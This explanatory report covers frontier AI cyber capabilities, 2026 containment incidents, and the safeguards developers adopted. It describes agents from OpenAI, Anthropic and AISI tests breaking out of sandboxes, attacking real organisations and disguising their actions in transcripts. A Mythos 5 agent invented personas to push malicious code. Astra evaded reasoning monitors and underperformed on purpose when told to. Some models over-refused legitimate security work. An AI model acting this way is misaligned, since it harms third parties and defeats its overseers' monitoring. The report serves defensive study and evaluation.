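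Hugging Face was the main victim. In its technical report, OpenAI says agents ran code on 41 of the platform's production workers (programs that process users' datasets), obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Sol agents also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. The agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services, and they gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

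Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The main events were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees agents leaving messages and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that they needn't stop it |
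| 4–5 July | Agents overload the software service, and responders find that agents have taken it over |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts cyber tests after fixing the flaws it has found |
| 8 July | Agents get online again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has detected and stopped the intrusion itself, discloses it |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its agents' activity, which it then connects to Hugging Face |

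OpenAI's systems raised alarms before the breach. The larger failure was that people who saw parts of the problem didn't recognise its significance or stop the tests for long enough.

The agents also tampered with evidence. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained passages where an agent had successfully disguised what it was doing, though all the cases they saw were small. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately used. Even so, evaluators who rely on transcripts to detect cheating need a second record that the model can't alter, such as network logs.

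Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and spent six days at OpenAI. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so their counts are approximate. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they mentioned every important redaction. Their investigation did not cover the company's plans for preventing another breach.

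### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cyber test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. It found six runs in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In August it found another case, from January. Irregular had built all the test environments involved.

Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but the environments were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompts also didn't specify where Claude could look for the flag.

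| Model | Who was affected | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials and user data, deleted records and continued after recognising that the company was real |
| Mythos 5 | The owners of 15 systems that installed its malicious software package, including a security company | Argued that it was in a simulation, and used stolen credentials to enter the security company's systems |
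| Internal research model | A company whose application it found after scanning about 9,000 targets | Broke in, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Third parties | Broke in after failing to abort its task |

Anthropic began its search on 23 July and had found the first three incidents by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, although it was still trying to reach one of them three days later. The other two hadn't noticed the intrusions. In a letter, the office of US Rep. Casar pointed out that the earliest incident known at the time had gone undetected for about three months. It also argued that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January case strengthens this criticism.

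Anthropic's first search missed that case because it left out a group of runs with internet access. Anthropic found the case later, while collecting transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet use. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It is much better evidence than the first search, although the review relied on Claude to recognise what another copy of Claude had done.

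In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model's values, because Claude had apparently believed that the targets were simulated. In its later assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. It had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence the model saw. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

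The same method undermined one of the encouraging findings from July, that the internal research model had stopped its attack on its own. In most of the reruns it continued, and Anthropic now says the original outcome may have been lucky.

### AISI's agents on the open internet

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

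Based on the counts, 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of bounds (21%), compared with 1 of Sol's 35 (3%). These rates aren't a fair comparison because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public offers to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but a maintainer recognised it as malicious and refused it. The agent also sent harmful files to real people, one of whom was suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

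The set-up contributed in several ways. AISI had enabled internet access so that agents could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its scope. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but gave no rules for using the internet. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so a faulty prompt can't explain all of the misbehaviour.

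The activity started on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the agents had been active for up to three days because nobody had been watching the evaluation live.

Agents have also misbehaved outside these tests. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

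### Does Astra stay in scope?

AISI later used simulations to test whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install. AISI found that Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version with its cyber classifiers off completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

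If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits the percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. With those counts, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 0.6% of the time. These counts are inferred from rounded figures, and the actual numbers may differ.

OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. Socket quotes the company as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. Both results could be correct, because a model may stay in scope in one situation and not in another. AISI's figure also counts completed attacks, so a more skilled model would score higher even if it attempted them no more often. But AISI's result does show that OpenAI's 0% can't be taken as a general measure of whether Astra stays in scope.

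### What testers changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It soon resumed internal ones, but Reuters reported that it kept outside testing of unreleased models on hold for several weeks. Outside tests were running again by 31 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the practices the company now expects from anyone who tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards.

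The test environment must have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each task can be solved. During the test, a live monitor must alert a person and end the run if the model leaves the permitted scope.

Anthropic also now tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access." The old wording was false in all four incidents and gave Claude a reason to treat real systems as simulated, whereas an instruction still applies if somebody has left a connection open.

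OpenAI is adding two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk tests. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires automatic monitoring of written reasoning in all evaluations and reinforcement-learning runs that use tools. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A rule like this might have changed the outcome on 27 June, when staff linked the alert to real agent activity but let the test continue.

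AISI now requires a justification for giving agents internet access and is introducing live monitoring and extra checks that tasks are solvable. Before publishing its report, AISI told GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted. Anthropic is setting up a regular process for publishing findings about model behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when.

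Some of these changes make the tests less realistic. Real attackers can use the internet, so a model without it may score too low. Evaluators can reduce this problem by supplying the necessary tools and documents inside the sealed environment. If a monitor ends a run early, evaluators may not learn what the model would have done next, so they should report stopped runs separately from failures.

### Would the new controls have worked?

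Most of the evidence for the new controls comes from applying them to old incidents. OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had used hindsight to improve its monitoring of this type of behaviour. If the deployed monitors benefited from that work, the result is weaker evidence that they would catch something unfamiliar.

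Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. Separate monitors that read models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. This is a good reason to supplement monitoring with network controls, which don't depend on the model's reasoning.

Newer models also behave better in Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it's unclear how they would behave on the real internet. Even if the true rate were far lower, evaluators couldn't safely rely on the model to avoid harmful actions, because they run these tests thousands of times.

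Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, and AISI plans a METR review. These reviews could find causes that the organisations missed, but they can't show how the new controls will perform against next-generation models.

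A period without incidents after testing resumed would also be weak evidence that harmful runs had become less frequent, unless it included a very large number of runs. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If runs were independent, testers would need about 70,000 without an incident to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. Runs aren't independent when agents share notes, as they did at OpenAI and AISI, so testers could need even more.

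## Choosing safeguards from the findings

GPT-6 Astra's ability to write working exploits is useful to both network attackers and defenders. A developer that finds such an ability can block it for everyone, limit it to vetted customers, or withhold the model. If the model broke into someone's systems during a test, the developer also needs controls on its own computers. Every control has drawbacks and leaves some of the risk in place.

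| Finding | Main control | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do work that mostly helps attackers, such as writing ransomware | Block it for everyone | Some defenders lose a useful tool | Jailbreaks, and other models that will do the work |
| The model can do work that attackers and security professionals both need, such as writing exploits | Trusted access, which unblocks it for vetted users only | Checks on applicants, and delays for unapproved defenders | Stolen accounts and dishonest customers |
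| Persistent users get past the model's refusals | Monitor accounts and set stricter limits for risky ones | Mistaken suspicion of legitimate users | Attackers who spread their requests over many accounts |
| The model attacks systems outside its task | Isolation and live monitoring | Computing power and slower research | Flaws in the isolation, and behaviour the monitor misses |
| The model improves faster than the controls | Pause development or withhold the model | Lost time and revenue | Progress at other companies |

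Developers usually combine safeguards. For Astra, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and put safety classifiers around it. OpenAI also searches activity records afterwards for misuse.

### Sorting requests to Fable 5

Anthropic has explained its blocking rules for Claude Fable 5 in unusual detail. It put the model back on sale in July 2026 after a suspension, and then Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should and shouldn't block. The list has four categories:

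| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, building exploits, moving between machines, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block it until Anthropic can better limit who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
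| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow it |

An attack on the hypothetical furniture maker would involve three of these categories. Scanning its website is low-risk dual use, building the exploit for the upload program is high-risk, and encrypting the payroll files for ransom is prohibited. Fixing the upload program is benign. Classifiers that worked as intended could allow the scan and still stop the attacker from building the exploit, which took half of the 80 hours in the earlier example.

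Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits. For instance, a company may want to test whether its security software would notice an intruder who was trying to hide. Anthropic blocks requests for help with these techniques anyway because it thinks attackers would gain far more from them than defenders would.

Blocking the high-risk category is harder to justify, because it covers the daily work of penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems. Whether that work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and whether the system's owner has agreed. A classifier has to rely mostly on the text of the conversation, which can be the same for a criminal as for a tester with a signed contract.

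Classifiers also make mistakes, so Anthropic adds a safety margin. It sets them to allow only requests that look very clearly safe, knowing that this will block some that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, so that model's classifiers still block many low-risk requests and some benign ones.

*Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a press report from the launch, explains that users could choose to have blocked requests passed to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8. A harmless request blocked by mistake then gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. An attacker gets only what Opus 4.8 would have given him anyway, without the added capabilities of Fable 5. He could still misuse Opus 4.8, so that model needs its own safeguards.

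### How many harmless requests to block

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. It therefore stops 990 harmful requests and misses 10, but it also blocks 49,950 harmless ones (5% of 999,000). Fewer than 2% of the requests it blocks are harmful:

990 ÷ (990 + 49,950) = 1.9%

The classifier has a small error rate on harmless requests, but these outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so it still blocks far more harmless requests than harmful ones.

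A classifier typically scores each request for how dangerous it looks, and the developer chooses the score at which it blocks. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The strict and lenient settings below are also invented, but they show the usual pattern:

| Setting | Harmful caught | Harmless blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are harmful |
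|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lenient | 90% | 1% | 100 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Middle | 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Strict | 99.9% | 20% | 1 | 199,800 | 0.5% |

Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one stops 90 more harmful requests and blocks 39,960 more harmless ones, or 444 for each harmful request stopped. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one stops only 9 more harmful requests and blocks another 16,650 harmless ones for each. The strict setting would be hard to justify if the harmful requests were for port scans. It might be reasonable if any one of them could produce a zero-day exploit for a hospital's systems, especially if users blocked by mistake still get an answer from a weaker model.

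Information about the user can improve this trade-off. If account histories placed the same 1,000 harmful requests within a group of 10,000 requests, the middle setting would block only 450 harmless requests in that group, and 69% of its blocks would be correct. This is a good reason for OpenAI to refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky. OpenAI also gives its monitoring of those users more context, which may help it catch an attacker who splits a job into harmless-looking pieces. A new account has no history, though, so this method is much weaker against someone who keeps opening new accounts.

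In Anthropic's early data for Fable 5, more than 95% of sessions never fell back to the weaker model. That figure covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities as well as cyber, and it doesn't separate mistaken blocks from correct ones. Because it averages over all users, it could also hide frequent blocks for a few, such as security analysts. It also predates the model's suspension, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the model returned with additional limits.

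### A line that moves with other models

Anthropic decides which vulnerability searches to block based on what other models can do. It wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that are "not easily found by other widely available models". If a free model could find the flaw in the furniture maker's upload program, attackers could already find it, and blocking Fable 5 would mainly hinder the people who maintain the program. If only Fable 5 could find it, blocking the search would keep the flaw from attackers for a while. A search that is blocked in July could therefore be allowed in December because other models have improved, even if Fable 5 hasn't changed.

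Anthropic relies on a long-standing view among security professionals that defenders gain more than attackers when people find flaws and report them responsibly. It doesn't apply this view to exploits. Attackers can build an exploit from a public report or the patch itself, so Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits even when the flaw is already known.

The rule for vulnerabilities is sensible but hard to apply. A request to search some code looks the same whether the flaw in it is easy or hard to find, so a classifier may have to judge the difficulty from the model's answer. The rule could also miss differences in cost. If Fable 5 could find a flaw for $50 that other models could also find, but only for $5,000, it would still help an attacker considerably.

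Standards may also slip. If every developer decides what to block based on what the others allow, one permissive release lowers the standard for all of them. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, which gives a rough idea of how long a block on a closed model stays useful.

### Access for vetted users

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations powerful models for defensive work. In a post about expanding the programme, Anthropic said it had not released such models to everyone because a general release needed safeguards that were both strong and precise, and neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet.

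Anthropic later offered one underlying model as two products. Fable 5 has classifiers and is available to anyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to approved organisations. This lets Anthropic sell the model's general abilities widely without giving every customer its full hacking ability. However, that ability is still in Fable 5, and a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers could expose it.

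Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that on 6 October the company expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which gives qualifying security professionals access to advanced cyber abilities with fewer blocks. Security teams apply for whichever of the three tiers suits their work. Every tier includes Anthropic's most capable models, such as Mythos 5.1, so the tiers presumably differ in what customers can do with the models. Glasswing's members move into the Specialized Access tier.

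OpenAI started its equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. By April it had several levels of verification, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Individuals could verify their identity online, while companies applied through their OpenAI representative. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers of access that the company offered in August under the name Daybreak.

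Daybreak Blue is for most defenders. It gives them OpenAI's general models without the usual system-level blocks, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for people whose authorised work includes building exploits or attacking a client's systems, and it adds models that OpenAI has trained for this work. Individuals and organisations can apply for either tier. OpenAI checks their identity, requires legal declarations, restricts what they may use the models for and monitors them. Since 1 September it has also required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful.

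OpenAI measured how often its models complete requests for advanced cyber work, such as bypassing a login or gaining administrator rights:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the system-level blocks made almost no difference on this test, because Sol itself is also trained to refuse such requests. Daybreak Blue is still useful for ordinary defensive work, which the blocks sometimes interrupt and this test leaves out. But a penetration tester with Blue access would still get very little help with exploits. The figures measure only how often a model complied, so some of the responses they count may be wrong.

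One of OpenAI's examples shows why it is important to vet users carefully. OpenAI asked four versions of its models for a tool that gets past a Mac's password protection and decrypts the browser's cookies. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A tester might need such a tool to show a client what an intruder could take, but a thief would word the request the same way. If a criminal passes the checks or takes over an approved account, a model that completes 95% of these requests is much more useful than one that completes 2%.

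OpenAI released Astra in stages. Fortune (2026) reports that a limited set of business customers, including some in Daybreak, got it on 3 September, with other paying users due to follow within days. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that the widely available version can review code for security flaws but refuses to write even a demonstration exploit. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access for advanced cyber work first, then expand that access through Daybreak Blue. Caution was one reason for the gradual release, but an OpenAI spokesperson also told Fortune that Astra is a very large model and that the company needed time to add computing capacity.

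OpenAI added a restriction on where customers can connect from for GPT-6 Cyber, the Astra-based security model it released in November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* (Riley, 2026) reports that the first users were selected Daybreak Red customers and that API requests must come from approved networks by default. Someone who stole a customer's password would then also need access to that customer's network.

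OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets that a researcher has authorised. In a test that placed deliberately weak systems around a hard task, the model attacked something out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With OpenAI's safety instructions added, no such attacks occurred. The test only covers a model that strays from its task. A dishonest customer could still list a victim's network as an authorised target.

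Google also gave vetted defenders first access to its Gemini 4 Argon in September, so the three developers now follow broadly similar policies. These policies favour organisations that can prove they do security work. The furniture maker has no security team to apply for access, so it depends on the benign category or on a vendor that has access.

### Complaints about blocked work

Security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model OpenAI had made for vetted professionals, kept refusing legitimate requests. The 57.3% completion rate supports their complaint. OpenAI responded by training GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less. Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps, the company that helped AISI build Zero Energy, said that in under a day the new model finished some work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of occasional effort. He also said that fewer unnecessary refusals let researchers spend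 more time checking their findings. OpenAI chose this testimonial for its launch announcement, so it is weak evidence about the typical customer.

Fable 5's blocks have also annoyed users outside security. One user reported that the model handed basic questions about cancer to a weaker model. Anthropic had warned at launch that the safeguards could block harmless requests. It said it had tuned them conservatively to release the model both safely and quickly, and that it planned to improve them. Anthropic has since changed the biology classifiers so that they block far fewer harmless requests, and it says it is still working to reduce false positives across the safeguards on Fable 5 and 5.1.

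OpenAI warned of similar problems before it released Astra. It expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, including in long-running agent tasks and work that doesn't seem related to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, a user may be able to review the action and continue. When a company uses Astra through the API, however, the task stops, which could be a serious failure for a security team responding to a break-in.

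Both companies accept that their safeguards block some legitimate work and promise to make them more precise. Better classifiers would help, but they can't remove the conflict over high-risk work, where attackers and defenders may make identical requests. The best hope for defenders who make those requests is for the companies to vet more people, and to do it faster.

### Controls inside the company

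Restrictions on customers cannot prevent harm a model causes before release, so OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of Critical models. The company introduced several of these safeguards in August.

The most basic safeguard is isolation. OpenAI now runs code written by its models in stronger sandboxes. It also reconfigured its research environment to remove shared services that might be vulnerable and to reduce standing access rights. By November, it was training frontier models without live internet access, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape these environments or contact agents they shouldn't be able to reach. These exercises can find holes, but a failed escape is weak evidence of security if little effort went into the attempt.

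OpenAI also encrypts its saved copies (checkpoints) of Astra. A thief who stole an unencrypted checkpoint could run the model on their own machines, where OpenAI's classifiers, account checks and monitoring wouldn't apply. Encryption makes a stolen checkpoint useless without the key, but it can't stop someone who also steals the key or an employee authorized to use it.

Nearly everything OpenAI's models do is harmless, so monitoring them raises the same base-rate problem as screening customers' requests. OpenAI monitors in several stages. Detectors that use little compute inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the compute needed for the work it monitors. Since 7 August it has required monitoring whenever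 Astra uses tools inside the company, and it also monitors customers' tool use.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it, which weakens this safeguard. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests where the model was told to evade monitoring.

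The same document reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Astra may behave better, and OpenAI's other tests support this. But if its reasoning is also less revealing, some of the drop could be because the monitors detect less of the misbehaviour. Isolation is valuable partly because it works the same way whatever the model writes.

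### The August 2026 pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI suspended research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, because it needed time to build these controls. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause affected some of Astra's training. On 7 August, when it could not rule out that the model was Critical, OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new security requirements. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and a few smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

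Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over cyber concerns. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release months earlier, but that decision only limited customers' access. OpenAI also interrupted development, which is the right response if a model could do damage from inside the company. However, OpenAI cited both Astra's early results and the breach, in which Astra had not taken part, so test results alone might not have led to the same pauses.

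A pause reduces risk permanently only if the company uses the time to change something. OpenAI used its pause to move work into more secure environments, starting with safety research. Fortune (2026) also lists more monitoring of agents and better isolation among the changes. OpenAI says the changes brought great cost and delays but gives no figure. It released Astra 27 days after saying the model might be Critical.

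### GPT-6.2 and its cyber version

OpenAI later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company's next major release came on 17 November, when paying users got access to GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol Critical for cyber. The models had become easier to jailbreak, so OpenAI changed how they handle high-risk requests. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card as saying that the company adjusted what the models refuse "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". He thinks this solved only part of the problem. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is also better than its predecessor at evading the monitoring of its reasoning.

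OpenAI tightened the terms for less restricted use. For the first Astra, it had planned to expand advanced access through Daybreak Blue. At the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, it planned to offer the model with reduced cyber refusals only to customers it had separately approved for Daybreak Red. Approved customers are still monitored, and even they can't get some of the most dangerous kinds of help.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* argues that OpenAI began selling publicly the kind of ability it had restricted to approved security teams two weeks earlier with GPT-6 Cyber. This argument overlooks the public version's refusals and classifiers, but the underlying abilities may be similar, since Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable to the first Astra except on long tasks with many steps. The difference between the public and restricted products therefore depends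 heavily on safeguards, and the drop in jailbreak resistance makes the criticism harder to dismiss.

On 2 December OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Cyber, again limiting early access to eligible customers, who can use it through OpenAI's own services or Amazon's cloud. OpenAI is also funding up to $25 million in Amazon cloud credits for cyber work in essential services. Each eligible customer can receive $50,000, so the fund would cover 500 organisations at that amount.

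## Testing the safeguards and grading a bypass

Testers measure how well a model's safeguards hold by attacking them. They must first decide which answers count as failures, who will attack and for how long, and whether to use single prompts or long tasks. Two teams that decide differently can get very different results for the same model.

### Scoring the request and the answer

The topic of a conversation is a poor guide to whether the model did anything wrong. Oathout and colleagues point out that an explanation of ransomware and working ransomware share a topic, but only the working ransomware can lock a hospital's files. They recommend that a red team write down its scoring rules before testing, because two reviewers without rules can read the same conversation and disagree about whether there is a problem.

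Scale's graders give each conversation two scores. The first, "request posture", covers what the user asked for. Graders set it from the prompt alone, before reading the model's answer, because a prompt looks more malicious when the answer is dangerous. The second, "capability uplift", measures how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. Graders judge this by what the user would still have to do. A user who gets working code only has to find a target, while one who gets an explanation also has to write the code.

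Scale then combines the two scores into a severity grade: P0 for critical findings, P1 for high and P2 for medium. The more harmful the request, the less help it takes for the model to fail. Describing a method is enough if the user names a victim, but the model can also fail on a defensive question if it provides working attack code. A working scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. Graders score the conversation as a whole because three partial answers may add up to a complete tool.

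This is much better than scoring by topic, but the first score measures how a request is worded, not what the user intends. A thief who wants to scan the furniture maker's server could word the request as its web developer would. The graders would then record at most a medium finding, even though the thief would get the same scanner.

Scale's published results also give less detail than the method allows. In the September 2026 test, the AI judge gave each answer only a yes or no, so the most permissive model's 44% violation rate doesn't show how many of the answers were critical or how much of the code would have worked. Scale sells this kind of testing and benefits when companies worry about the results, but the two strictest models stayed under 1% on the same prompts, a gap too large to attribute to Scale's commercial interest.

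### Legitimate requests as a control

A model that refused everything would have had no violations in that test. To catch excessive refusals, testers also need legitimate requests, preferably ones that closely resemble the harmful ones. Scale's red team writes four versions of a request on the same topic and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

*FORTRESS* (2025), an earlier benchmark from Scale AI, pairs each of 500 harmful prompts about weapons, political violence or crime with a harmless counterpart. Experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for grading each answer, which leaves the AI judges less room for interpretation than a general instruction to look for harm. Each model gets a risk score for its answers to the harmful prompts and an over-refusal score for its answers to the harmless ones. A good model should score low on both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now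 a very old model, had a low risk score of 14.09 out of 100 but the highest over-refusal score.

Pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless counterpart helps testers see why a model refuses. Suppose two models each refuse 90% of the harmful prompts, but one refuses 5% of the harmless counterparts and the other refuses 60%. The first model can usually distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, while the second refuses mostly because of the topic.

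Pairs of legitimate and harmful requests are harder to write for work that both attackers and penetration testers do, because the two requests may be identical. Safeguard testers then have to decide whether a refusal is an error. Anthropic intends Fable 5 to refuse penetration testing for now, so a refusal is correct by the company's rules, but a security firm wanting to use the model would count it as a failure. Over-refusal rates from different companies are therefore comparable only if the companies agree on what a model should allow.

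### One prompt or a long task

Each of Scale's 1,849 prompts was a single message, but real attackers rarely stop after one refusal, and a model that refuses at first may comply later. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes how the networking company Cisco tested 15 closed models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks spread over more than 1,400 conversations.

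Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed about 18% of the time on single prompts and 73% in conversations. The failure rate rose from a few per cent to nearly 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from a few per cent to between 11% and 16% for Anthropic's models. Not every model did worse in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high failure rate on single prompts but the lowest of all in conversations, at about 8%, so a buyer who relied on the single-prompt ranking would have passed it over.

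A model's settings also affect the results. One version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast failed 88% of the time in conversations, but turning on its reasoning mode cut this by more than 40 percentage points. Testers should report the settings they used and ideally test the ones customers get by default.

A conversation is still easier to grade than an agent that works on its own for hours. Oathout and colleagues advise testing a model the way attackers use it, as a coding agent that writes and runs code, and having cyber experts judge whether what it built is dangerous. Testers also need to record when the safeguards intervened. If the safeguards stop an agent only when it starts encrypting the furniture maker's payroll files, that would count as a successful block in a simple tally, even though the attacker would already have a working exploit and control of the server.

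### Skill, money and hours

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, has measured how much the attacker's skill matters. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes how FAR.AI staff collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques and wrote software to combine them. They then ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models, covering cyber misuse and four kinds of weapons-related misuse. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of these domains.

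| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found for $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found for $14,200 |

An expert-guided attack was about 12 times as likely to succeed as a random one on Grok 4.5 (77% versus 6.3%), and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A test by unskilled attackers could therefore make weak safeguards look strong.

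FAR.AI says a universal jailbreak for the two stronger models costs more than $14,200, which slightly overstates what its search showed. If each attack had the same independent chance of success and a jailbreak cost $4,700 on average, a search costing $14,200 would find nothing about 5% of the time. The search therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only an average cost below roughly $4,700. Even $4,700 is about 80 times the cost for Grok. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that such comparisons were missing because developers usually compared a new model's safeguards only with its predecessor's.

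The attacks also only combined known techniques, and an attacker with a new one might do better. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the two models on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak.

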